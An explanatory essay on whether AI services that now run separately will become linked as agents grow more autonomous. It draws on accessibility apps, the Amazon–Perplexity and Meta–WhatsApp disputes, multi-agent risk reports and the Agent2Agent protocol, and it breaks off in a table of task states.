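# Will AI systems that now run separately stay separate as they become more autonomous?

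## What it means for AI systems to be separate

Many artificial intelligence (AI) services do one job for one user and exchange nothing with any other AI system. An app that describes photographs to a blind person and a filter that keeps spam out of an inbox can both work this way. Different companies may build the two, and if either shut down, the other would work just as well. Developers now also sell AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. An agent with access to someone's mail, files and web browser has many more chances to encounter other companies' software. Whether AI services will stay separate as they become more autonomous depends partly on what "separate" means.

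The describer takes in a photograph and sometimes a question. In Be My AI, the image-describing feature of the app Be My Eyes, the user takes a picture with her phone and gets a description back. She can then ask for more detail or send a picture from another angle, as Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Image to text assistance* explains. The describer affects things outside that conversation only through what the user does with the description, such as taking the right tin off a shelf.

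A spam filter uses an incoming message's sender address, routing record, words and links to estimate how likely the message is to be spam, then labels it. It can change only which folder the message lands in. The filter and the service that takes photographs of a kitchen shelf don't need each other, because neither uses the other's output as its input, and what is on the shelf is unrelated to whether a message is spam.

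### Agents, principals and links

Neither service is an AI agent as *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term. The report, which the Australian government commissioned, deals with agents that consist of a large language model (a model that takes instructions in ordinary language) and software that runs the model in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent. The describer answers when the user asks and then stops. The filter acts on every message without anyone's approval, but that is not enough to make it an agent, because it makes no plan and tries nothing else when a label turns out wrong.

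An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A common way to grade autonomy is by how much the principal still has to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale that begins with a system that performs a single automated task. One level up, the system performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control at any time. At the highest level, it performs all tasks without oversight. The describer and the filter are both at the lowest level. The compendium also distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent scores on tests.

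Other writers include interaction between agents in the meaning of "autonomous". *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines an autonomous system as one made up of agents that pursue their own goals and coordinate with one another in an environment full of other agents. Under that definition, more autonomy means more interaction, so the question of whether systems will stay separate is already answered. The narrower meaning, independence from the user, leaves the question open, because an agent could work unsupervised for a week on one company's spreadsheets without interacting with another AI system.

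A link is any channel through which one AI system changes what another does or what information it holds. System A has a link to system B if changing B's behaviour would change A's. Suppose the mail provider retrains its filter to let more messages through. The describer would still produce the same description of a given photograph of a shelf. If Be My Eyes replaced its describer, the filter would still label the same messages the same way. There is therefore no link between the two systems in either direction.

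Running the test in both directions is useful because it can succeed in one and fail in the other. The test also has to be about a specific pair of systems, since a system can be separate from one and closely tied to another. The spam filter is separate from the describer but closely tied to whatever software writes the spam. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch, an AI safety researcher, mentioned in passing an AI service that writes its customers' spam. If such a service gets a better model, the filter's labels change, even though no engineer connected the two systems.

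A direct link is one in which a system sends messages or tasks to another. An indirect link runs through something that both systems use, and there are several things it can run through:

- A shared file. One agent edits a document or a calendar, and another agent later reads it.
- A market. One program's trades move a price to which another program responds, as happened among trading algorithms in the 2010 flash crash, an example from Vincent Conitzer's talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*.
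- Training data. One system's output becomes material from which a later system learns. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) raises this possibility for Moltbook, a message board for AI agents: someone could filter the posts for the useful ones and train future systems on them.
- An underlying model. Two companies sell different products that run on the same model from a third company.

AI systems are separate if they have no direct link to each other. They can still affect each other through indirect links.

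The last item on the list does not quite pass the test as worded. If two apps run on one model and the maker of the first app rewrites its instructions, the second app is unaffected, but a change to the model alters both. It makes sense to apply the test to the model itself and count the two apps as indirectly linked because both depend on it. This link matters in practice because the apps tend to share faults. If the model misreads a kind of picture in one app, it will probably misread it in the other.

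The test also needs a limit, because one system can influence another through people. If the filter wrongly discards a message containing a photograph from the user's sister, the user never asks the other system to describe the photograph. Nearly every system would be linked to every other if such effects counted. It is more useful to count only channels that carry information without a person choosing to pass it on.

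### The two services around 2020

Around 2020, a blind person used unconnected tools to have her email read aloud and her pictures described. Screen readers, programs that speak the text on a screen, had been reading email aloud since the late 1990s, as a blind writer recalls in Truthdig's *How the Blind Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. Microsoft's Seeing AI, a 2017 app, was supposed to identify objects and people and read documents, but the writer found its descriptions spotty and still had to ask a sighted person what was in the day's post. Be My Eyes, which did not yet have an AI describer, connected blind users with sighted volunteers by video.

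Older automatic image captions were often just lists of tags. In *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), a report by the American Foundation for the Blind, the foundation's Alex Katsarakes gives an example: "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass."

Research prototypes did much more with the same self-contained design. *AI interpretability* (2020) describes an adapted Microsoft HoloLens headset whose cameras covered nearly 180 degrees around the wearer. Several computer-vision algorithms worked out who was nearby, where they were, what they were doing and where they were looking. A tracking model combined the results, and speakers above the ears played them as spatial sound. The wearer chose what to hear using controls on the wrist. The headset used its own cameras and models to produce this information about the people nearby.

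If the mail provider had tightened its spam filter overnight in 2020, the screen reader would have had fewer messages to read, but no picture descriptions would have changed. When a message contained a photograph, the user had to take it to the describing app herself, because nothing else connected the two services. The services probably didn't share a model either, since email classifiers and image captioners were usually separate models that different teams had trained on different data.

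### The same user in 2026

Apps that describe pictures have since moved to general-purpose models. Be My Eyes began rolling out Be My AI, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, in September 2023 (*Announcing 'Be My AI'*, 2023), and AFB dates its move to the newer GPT-4o to May 2024. The company's help page, *Using Be My AI*, names OpenAI as the firm that processes the photographs. Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 1 September, mentions only an AI provider in the United States, so the exact model behind the app today is uncertain. Google's describing app, Lookout, uses the company's own Gemini, according to Disability World, which also lists generative scene descriptions among Seeing AI's new features. Models like these also draft letters and run agents, so describing pictures is now one of their many uses.

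The apps can also reach more of what is on a computer. Be My Eyes (2026) announced in July that Mac users, like Windows users before them, could ask questions about whatever was on their screen, which may well be an open email. The screen reader JAWS has an AI agent for multi-step tasks (Double Tap, *The Big Catchup*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which are general assistants, can control other programs on a desktop computer, as Thurrott reported in August 2026.

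A single assistant can combine those abilities. For example, a blind user gives an assistant access to her mailbox and asks it to go through the morning's mail. It opens the inbox, finds four new messages and reads the first aloud. The second has a photograph attached, so the assistant sends the photograph to an image model, reads the description aloud and asks whether to reply. The assistant is an agent because it plans, acts, observes and repeats, and the user is its principal. This arrangement has several links that did not exist in 2020.

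| What changes | What changes as a result | Channel | Kind of link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mail provider makes its spam filter stricter | The assistant no longer reads out some messages or describes the pictures in them | The mailbox | Indirect |
| The assistant starts moving messages to the junk folder | The filter's later labels, if the filter learns from such corrections | The mailbox | Indirect |
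| A sender's AI agent words its emails differently | What the assistant reads out, and perhaps what it does next | The email itself | Direct |
| Another company retrains the image describer that the assistant calls | The description that the user hears | A request and a reply | Direct |
| A developer updates the model on which the assistant runs | The assistant, along with any describing app on the same model | The common model | Indirect |

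In the top row, the original pair is linked because the filter now affects which pictures get a description, without a person carrying anything between them. If the mail provider and the assistant's maker are different companies, this is also a cross-developer interaction, even if the companies have never spoken to each other. A cross-developer interaction is a link of either kind between systems that different developers built.

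In the junk-folder row, the direction of influence depends on whether the assistant has permission to move messages. If it may only read the mailbox, the filter affects the assistant but not the reverse. Once the user lets it move messages, the assistant can also affect the filter. Greater autonomy could therefore add a link between programs even though the user's computer still runs the same ones.

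The row about the image describer may not apply, because one general model could both read the mail and describe the photographs, leaving no second system to exchange messages with. Two services can stop being separate by merging as well as by being linked. A merger doesn't bring agents from different developers into contact, and it may even end such contact.

Whether training data links AI systems depends on which data is shared. Be My Eyes (2026) announced in February that it would give Meta video from its platform for training AI models, after similar work with Microsoft. This gives Meta's and Microsoft's models a common source of training data, which links them indirectly. But the company excludes images and responses from Be My AI, its image-description tool, and its privacy policy also forbids its AI provider to train on them. A change in how Be My AI describes things would therefore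 not reach Meta's models through this agreement.

Be My Eyes does pass on descriptions in one of its business services, Service AI. When a user seeks help from a company through this service, the policy allows Be My Eyes to give the company the user's photographs and questions, along with the answers. This links two AI systems if the company feeds the material to an AI system of its own, but not if a support worker only reads it.

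Company boundaries and developer boundaries do not always coincide. If a firm runs agents from three developers on its own premises, agents from different developers interact, but the firm governs all of them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may agree on rules for a shared environment, or the agents may meet in an open environment, such as the public internet, where nobody has authority over all of them.

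### Three claims and four views

The claim that AI systems are separate now is different from the claims that they will remain separate and that they should. Communications of the ACM's *Multimodal AI Connects the Digital Dots*, published soon after ChatGPT gained the ability to process images, says that most AI tools function as "separate islands of AI automation". It describes this as a shortcoming that engineers are working to remove, so it doesn't support the claim that separation will last or the claim that it should. Elezea (2016), a blog post, argued that users would benefit if Apple's assistant Siri and Amazon's Alexa could interact, but saw a wide gap between what users needed and what suited the companies' business. On that account, separation is bad for users but may persist anyway. Someone could also consistently believe that systems are growing together and that somebody ought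 to stop them.

Different evidence bears on each claim. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* describes most AI applications in use as assistants that answer users' questions. This is relevant to how separate systems are today, but it is better evidence about direct links than indirect ones, since a question-answering assistant may share its model with thousands of other products. It is weak evidence about 2030. Forecasters also have to specify which systems they mean, because separation might last for spam filters and end for agents that buy things. Counting links, now or in the future, cannot show whether they are good, because that depends on how they affect the people at either end.

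There are four views in this debate. The first is that separation will last, because most AI services will keep doing narrow jobs with few tools and will have little reason to contact anything else. The second is that companies will deliberately connect agents because delegating work is profitable. In 2020, for example, Critch imagined OpenAI selling Microsoft a service that summarises its customers' emails. Companies would connect the agents through agent protocols, which are published standards that let agents find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks. The third is that AI systems already affect one another through markets, data and shared models, even when they have no direct link. The fourth is that rules should determine which systems may connect, rather than commercial convenience or accident.

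## The view that AI services will stay mostly separate

People who think AI services will stay mostly separate expect few direct links between systems built by different developers. They can still expect each service to improve a great deal. A spam filter, for example, may catch more spam every year without ever needing to exchange a message with another company's agent. Supporters of this view can point to how engineers build reliable software, who pays when an agent makes a mistake, and what large platforms gain by keeping rivals' agents out.

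### Specialised modules

Programmers usually divide a large program into modules. Each module does one job and exchanges only a few agreed inputs and outputs with the rest of the program. A module that checks postcodes, for example, takes in a postcode and returns yes or no. The programmer who maintains it can rewrite its code without telling anyone, provided the answers still mean the same thing. She can test it on a list of good and bad postcodes, and if addresses go missing, she can quickly check whether her module is at fault. Meanwhile, other teams can work on their own modules or reuse hers.

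AI products already have this structure. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, ordinary code displays the page and converts the text into a form the neural network can process. The network produces the answer one piece at a time, and ordinary code handles each piece, for example by withholding a banned word.

Narrow inputs and outputs can also make a system more reliable. The chess program Stockfish takes a position and returns a move. Its developers wrote the rules of chess into it, so it doesn't return illegal moves, and they can judge each new version by whether it wins more games. In 2023 ChatGPT, which had learned to predict text, often proposed illegal moves. The best way to get good chess from ChatGPT would have been to connect it to Stockfish and relay its moves.

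Testing gets much harder when services can contact one another. Ten services that never interact need ten sets of tests. If any of the ten can message any other, there are also 45 pairs to test (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and with a hundred services there are 4,950. Messages in ordinary language make each pair harder to test, because a tester can't list everything one service might write to another.

The same reasoning can apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work. AGI might resemble a company more than a person, with a manager program that divides each job among specialist systems. To make a video essay, one system would write the script, a second would read it aloud and a third would draw the pictures. This may well work better than training a single network on finished videos, because far more text, speech and imagery is available separately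 than in that combined form. Each specialist could be excellent at its own task with almost no knowledge of anything else.

But the specialists in this example are not separate, because each has a direct link to the manager, which sends it a task and gets a result back. If the manager's developer rents the voice system from another firm because that is cheaper than collecting recordings and training a new model, the link is also a cross-developer interaction. Modular design is therefore a good reason to expect links between systems to be narrow, but it gives little reason to expect no links at all.

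The range of things a link can carry still matters. The chess engine Stockfish can influence the program that calls it only by returning moves, so a fault in Stockfish will lose games but do little other damage. Two agents that write to each other in ordinary language can pass on instructions, false claims or a customer's address. Modules with narrow links like Stockfish's would have many connections, but few of the kind that make agents from different developers hard to predict.

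A common objection to the view that AI services will stay separate is that a general model may do a specialized service's job well enough that nobody keeps the specialized service. That is roughly what happened when picture-describing apps moved to general-purpose models. This change weakens the claim that each service will keep doing one job, but merging several services into one model doesn't by itself link different developers' systems.

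General models also won't replace every specialist system. People who can do long multiplication still use calculators, and a general model that could learn to play strong chess might still call Stockfish because that takes less compute. The number of links between systems will depend on how many jobs have a specialist system worth calling, and on whether the general model's developer also owns it.

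### Liability and tight scope

A firm that puts an agent in front of its customers faces many of the consequences of the agent's errors. Customers may complain or sue, regulators may intervene, and the firm's reputation may suffer because its name is on the chat window. For an August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups that sell agents. They found that firms consistently give agents a narrower operating scope in riskier uses.

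An agent's scope is the range of tools and data it can use and how freely it can choose its next step. An agent with wider scope can solve more problems but can also go wrong in more ways. Inside a firm, wide scope is often acceptable because somebody can check the result before it does any harm. A programmer can test an agent's code, and an analyst can read a research agent's findings before acting on them. But when an agent answers customers directly, they see a wrong answer before anyone at the firm can check it.

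Suppose an insurer's agent handles 100,000 enquiries a month and gets one in a thousand wrong. If it can only quote the policy handbook, 100 customers a month get a wrong answer, which staff can correct. If it can also settle claims of up to £2,000, those 100 errors could cost the insurer as much as £200,000 a month. Many errors may also happen at once. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm can run many copies of one agent, so a single flaw can appear in all of them, which is unlikely in a workforce of people who think independently.

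Firms in this position tend to choose agents with narrow tasks. Some of these agents turn submitted documents into structured records. Others answer customers' questions by following a handbook of standard procedures. They search the firm's own documents, base their answers on what they find, and decline to answer if they find nothing relevant. Where a firm uses several agents in sequence, a router typically passes the whole enquiry to a specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time. Misunderstandings between the router and the specialist are unlikely because the specialist receives all the original information.

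A link to another firm's agent would make the liability problem worse. An owner can usually trace the cause of a single agent's mistake through the agent's records. But when two agents from different firms produce a bad outcome together, the fault may not lie in either one, and Reid and colleagues warn that such a failure may be beyond any single organisation's controls. A bank's compliance department would have to approve a connection that the bank could neither fully test nor correct on its own, and the easiest decision would be to refuse.

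This argument is strong for banks and insurers as they operate now, but it depends on how often agents fail. If the insurer's agent improved to one error in ten thousand, the insurer could raise the settlement limit to £20,000 without increasing its maximum monthly loss. Its current caution may then look expensive, especially if a rival lets its agent settle claims immediately and starts to win customers.

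Startups have less to lose and can design their business around autonomous agents from the beginning. Reid and colleagues thought startups might be the first to find uses for highly autonomous agents, but most of the agent startups they knew of were selling tightly scoped ones. So far, then, startups offer only modest support for the idea that bolder competitors will push everyone else toward agents with wider scope. Reid and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot of mid-2026, not a forecast. They consulted a selection of firms, so the findings can't show how common each practice is across the economy.

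Consumers are a bigger problem for this view. Someone who installs OpenClaw or Hermes, two agents that pursue open-ended requests with a lot of freedom, doesn't need a risk department's approval, and may accept the risk or never have thought about it. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents are starting to use firms' customer-facing services. The insurer can therefore limit its own agent to a short list of procedures and still have it chatting with another developer's agent, a direct link the insurer never decided to create. To prevent this, the insurer would have to detect outside agents and turn them away, as some large platforms already try to do.

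### Amazon and Perplexity

A platform can lose money when agents use it on people's behalf. An online shop earns money from advertisements and from recommendations that tempt customers to buy more, and an agent that goes straight to the requested product skips both. The shop may also have legitimate security concerns. Both concerns appear in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. The Assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place an order on her instructions.

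Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. To win under the CFAA, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, and that Perplexity ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

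On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, and that the customer's permission was not enough. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she ordered Perplexity to stop using agents to access Amazon's systems and to destroy the data the agents had obtained. The appeals court suspended the injunction before it took effect.

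That court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026 after examining how the Assistant worked. The Assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The user's computer carried out those instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges concluded the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims against Perplexity.

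The judges treated the Assistant as a tool, not as a person who could access a computer in the legal sense. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for using agents, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its other evidence of harm, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, weak and abstract.

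But the court limited its decision to the two anti-hacking laws and to the facts before it. Cooley points out that the result could be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers communicate directly with the website. Many future autonomous agents could work this second way, running on their developer's servers while the user's computer is switched off. The judges also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

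Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

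At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one of Amazon's claims, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, a federal judge in California cut back the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has made a final decision on whether Perplexity's agent may shop on Amazon.

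Amazon also took a more direct step on 20 September, when it began blocking Muse, an AI agent from its business partner Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the places where Muse could shop. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

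The August ruling took away one legal means of keeping agents out, at least for now, but it didn't oblige Amazon to let any agent in. A website can still block an agent that it detects. If an agent looks like an ordinary customer's browser, the website may have to enforce its terms instead, possibly against the customer. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments below McCarthy's post, sees a difficult choice over how easily websites should be able to enforce such terms. Easy enforcement may expose people to serious legal risk for visiting a site without first checking its rules, but without it, a company that has clearly refused access may have little way to enforce that refusal.

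Amazon is less opposed to connection in its explanation of its policy than in its lawsuit. A spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, and argued that such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Restaurants and airlines work with these companies, often on negotiated terms. Amazon may be excluding agents now so that it can decide later which ones to admit and at what price. If so, the dispute is weak evidence that the systems will stay separate.

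A visit from a shopping agent also may not always connect two AI systems. If the agent reads a fixed list of products and prices, no second AI system is involved. If an AI system selects the products based on the customer's history, the agent's clicks can change what that system shows next, and the selection can change what the agent buys. Blocking the agent prevents both kinds of contact, so the number of blocked agents would overstate how many links between AI systems a platform had prevented.

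### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Meta, whose agent Amazon turned away, has also kept other companies' assistants off WhatsApp, its messaging service. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and several smaller assistants used to reach people through WhatsApp's business interface, which lets companies exchange messages with customers. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude providers whose main offering was AI. The ban applied immediately to new providers, and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available.

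The ban exempted companies that used AI to support some other service. A shop could still use another company's model to answer customers' questions, as Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions* explains. General assistants that might compete with Meta AI had to leave. The terms therefore favoured narrow services such as customer-service bots, which the separation view expects to last.

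Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms banning rival assistants from WhatsApp while it investigated. The European Commission opened an investigation the same month and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. Meta readmitted rival assistants in March for a fee, but the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee would exclude them as the ban had. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Turkish Competition Board has also ordered Meta to let rival assistants operate on terms that don't make their services impractical or uneconomic.

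In the European case, the Commission alleges that Meta abused a dominant position, which Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits. Its preliminary view is that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. WhatsApp has many users, and people find it hard to leave a messaging service when their friends are on it. To impose temporary measures, which it rarely does, the Commission had to show a probable infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

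The Commission's case was stronger because Meta had previously admitted rival assistants. When a dominant company refuses access for the first time, the authority generally has to show that competitors can't do without that access. Klotz and Rama, in *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*, explain that the threshold can be lower if the company withdraws access it once gave. A platform that never admitted other companies' agents would therefore be harder to force open, which may give a cautious company a reason not to admit them.

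Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* reports that Meta has five working days to comply. If it doesn't, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had returned to WhatsApp and that Meta planned to challenge the decision.

The Commission has since published the full text of the decision, which MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises. Meta had argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that its fees gave them meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments. Its order can last for up to three years while it completes the investigation, so the order may expire or change before the underlying question is settled.

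The European case is better evidence than the American one that authorities can force a platform to open. The Ninth Circuit only declined to stop Perplexity, whereas the Commission required Meta to admit its competitors. But the Commission could act because Meta appeared dominant and had withdrawn access it used to offer. An insurer with a small market share, or a new app that has always been closed, would probably not meet both conditions. Forced access is therefore likely to matter mainly on a few very large platforms, though many people use them.

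Access to WhatsApp also doesn't give assistants access to one another, so regulators can put two assistants in the same app without connecting them. When ChatGPT answers someone on WhatsApp, it exchanges messages with that person and has no direct link to Meta AI. An order requiring a company to let outside agents give tasks to its own agents would be a stronger test of forced access.

### What would refute the view

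If the claim is only that most AI services will stay separate, it is almost impossible to refute. There are so many spam filters, document readers and other small services that they could remain the majority even if people did nearly all their shopping, banking and travel through agents that constantly exchanged messages, so it makes more sense to count tasks than services.

Researchers could examine the tasks that the most widely used assistants and the customer-facing services of a few hundred large companies complete in an ordinary month. They would measure the share of tasks in which systems from different developers sent each other messages or work. If that share stayed above half for a year, the claim that AI services were mostly separate would be wrong. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it fits the word "mostly", and choosing it in advance would stop either side from moving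 it later.

The count would have to leave out demonstrations and short trials, since companies often announce connections that few customers use. It would also exclude agents from one developer that pass work among themselves. A general model that replaced several specialized models would lower the count, even though the product had become broader. Indirect links would need a separate measurement.

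Some evidence could come sooner. Banks and insurers have strong reasons to restrict their agents, so the argument from liability would look much weaker if they began to let customers' agents open accounts and settle claims without a person checking. If Amazon voluntarily admitted rivals' shopping agents on terms their developers accepted, its current blocks would look more like a bargaining tactic than lasting exclusion. The case for lasting separation would be stronger if agents became far more reliable and firms still limited them to a few fixed procedures.

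## The view that agents from different developers will be connected by design

A company that turns outside agents away today may admit them once both sides agree how an agent should identify itself, ask for work and pay. People who expect agents from different developers to be connected by design think such agreements will become routine. Software companies have already published protocols for this, so much of the technical groundwork exists. The prediction that agents will use them widely depends on forecasts about competition and delegation, which are much less certain.

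### From wide deployment to contact

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue briefly that AI systems will commonly interact. They expect technical progress and publicity to keep driving adoption, even in high-stakes fields such as financial trading and military strategy. They also expect agents that act autonomously and adapt while in use to have an advantage over systems that don't adapt or that keep a human in the loop. The more widely people deploy such agents, the more often the agents will interact.

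By 2025, according to Hammond and colleagues, groups of AI agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders. It is fairly safe to predict that adoption will continue. The inference could still fail, because the AI systems that spread may not be agents. A hospital that buys a program to read X-rays has adopted AI without acquiring anything that could contact another company's system.

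The claim about competitive advantage is a forecast, and most of the argument depends on it. An agent that can book a hotel room at three in the morning will sometimes get it before one that has to wait for its user to wake up. But the value of speed depends on the cost of mistakes, and insurers and banks currently limit what their agents can do because mistakes are expensive. An agent that adapts while in use is also harder to test, because it changes after testing. The advantage is therefore likely to appear first where errors are easy to undo, as with hotel bookings that can be canceled for free, and may take much longer to appear in insurance claims.

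The last step, from wide deployment to frequent contact, is partly arithmetic. If a share *a* of travellers book through agents, a share *b* of hotels answer through agents, and travellers with agents choose the same hotels as everyone else, then two agents would meet in a share *a* × *b* of bookings. They would meet in one booking in a hundred if a tenth of each side used agents, and in one in four if half of each side did. Contact would be rare at first and then grow faster than adoption. That fits Hammond and colleagues' caveat that such deployments were still rare in 2025, or limited to controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

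Some of those meetings would be between two agents from the same developer. If each developer's market share is the same among travellers as among hotels, the chance that two agents come from different developers is one minus the sum of the squared shares. That chance is 80% in a market with five equal developers, and 32% in a market where one developer has an 80% share and another has 20%. So if half of travellers and half of hotels use agents, agents from different developers would meet in 20% of bookings in the first market and 8% in the second.

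The calculation depends on agents pairing up at random, and they may not. A travel company could steer its assistant's users towards hotels that run its software. The inference fails altogether if travellers' agents fill in hotels' ordinary booking forms.

### Copying and delegation

Critch reached a similar conclusion in 2020, before companies sold agents like these. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he discussed *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a paper he wrote with David Krueger. One of its premises, the multiplicity thesis, is that once someone learns how to hand work to one powerful AI system, other people will have reasons to copy the system or gain a share of control over it. As a result, there would soon be many systems and many people instructing them.

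Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of people and the number of AI systems. One person instructing one system is single-single delegation, and many people instructing many systems is multi-multi delegation. Critch wanted the classification to guide research. He thought human extinction was most likely to come from the combined effects of many AI systems and the institutions using them, which no single company had a commercial reason to prevent. Work on making one assistant obey one user would not address those effects.

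The claim about copying has held up well so far. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offer general assistants that do many of the same things. Companies also copied the idea of an agent protocol. IBM had its own, which merged with Google's in August 2025.

But copying also removes one reason for agents to connect. If the traveller's assistant is about as capable as the hotel's, she needs the hotel's agent mainly because it can see which rooms are free and offer a price. Agents from different developers would therefore have most reason to connect where their principals control different things, such as rooms, money, medical records or permission to enter a building, and that reason doesn't disappear as models improve.

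People and companies often delegate to one another, as when travellers have travel agents deal with hotels on their behalf. The claim that AI systems will do the same is a forecast. A chain of delegation may stop at ordinary software, such as the hotel's reservation database. It may also stay within one company, if a developer's manager agent hands work only to that developer's specialist agents. Many systems would then share the work without any interaction between agents from different developers.

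Neither argument shows that companies would plan the contact, but planning it would save development work. When engineers in supply chains and finance began deploying several agents together, agents built on different frameworks couldn't pass work to one another without custom code for each pairing, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Linking 200 personal assistants to 1,000 hotel agents this way would take 200,000 connections. With a common protocol, developers would need to build only one for each agent, or 1,200 in total.

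A shared protocol reduces the work of building connections, but companies still have to decide which ones to trust. The hotel would still be dealing with 200 assistants it hadn't tested, so it would have the same concerns that lead banks to refuse connections. A shared protocol is therefore most useful to companies that already want to work together. Huawei, for example, has made the Agent2Agent protocol the standard way for Celia, the assistant in its operating system, to deal with agents inside apps. In a deliberate but narrow link between two developers' systems, Tencent is integrating its messaging app WeChat so that an assistant like Celia can start messages and calls there, with what the foundation describes as dual authorisation.

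### Booking a room through Agent2Agent

Google published the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The current version, 1.0, dates from 12 March 2026. On 17 August A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation whose backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, but they don't necessarily all use it.

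Suppose a traveller asks her personal agent for a room in Lisbon for two nights, with free cancellation and a total price of no more than €300. A hotel there runs an agent from a different developer, and the two agents have never exchanged a message.

The personal agent first looks for the hotel's agent card, which is a structured file. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, an agent publishes its card at a fixed location on its website. The personal agent can also get the card from a catalogue or from its own settings. The card names the hotel's agent and its provider, describes the agent's skills with example requests, and lists, in order of preference, the addresses and connection types it accepts. The personal agent takes the first option it can use and states which version of A2A it is using. If it leaves the version out, the hotel's agent must assume the older version 0.3.

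The card also lists the ways a caller can prove its identity. One common way is a token, a string of characters that an account provider issues so that the agent doesn't need the traveller's password. The hotel's agent has to check the caller's permissions at every operation, not only at the start, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains. If another guest's agent asks about the traveller's booking, it should get the same answer as for a booking that doesn't exist. Otherwise it could find out who was staying at the hotel by trying one booking after another.

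Next, the personal agent sends a message. Each part of a message can be text, a file, a link or structured data, so the request could include a sentence about the room and a small table with the dates and price limit. If the personal agent only asked whether the hotel has parking, the hotel's agent can reply with a single message. For a booking, the hotel's agent opens a task, which has an identifying number and a state that both sides can follow. Version 1.0 has eight working states and an unspecified ninth as a technical placeholder.

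| Task state | What it could mean for the booking | Is the task over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | The hotel's agent has received the request | No |
| Working | It is checking rooms and rates | No |
| Input required | It needs to know whether the traveller wants a double or a twin | No, it waits |
| Authorisation required | It needs approval or a credential before it can go on | No, it waits |
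| Completed | It has booked the room | Yes |
| Failed | The reservation system stopped responding | Yes |
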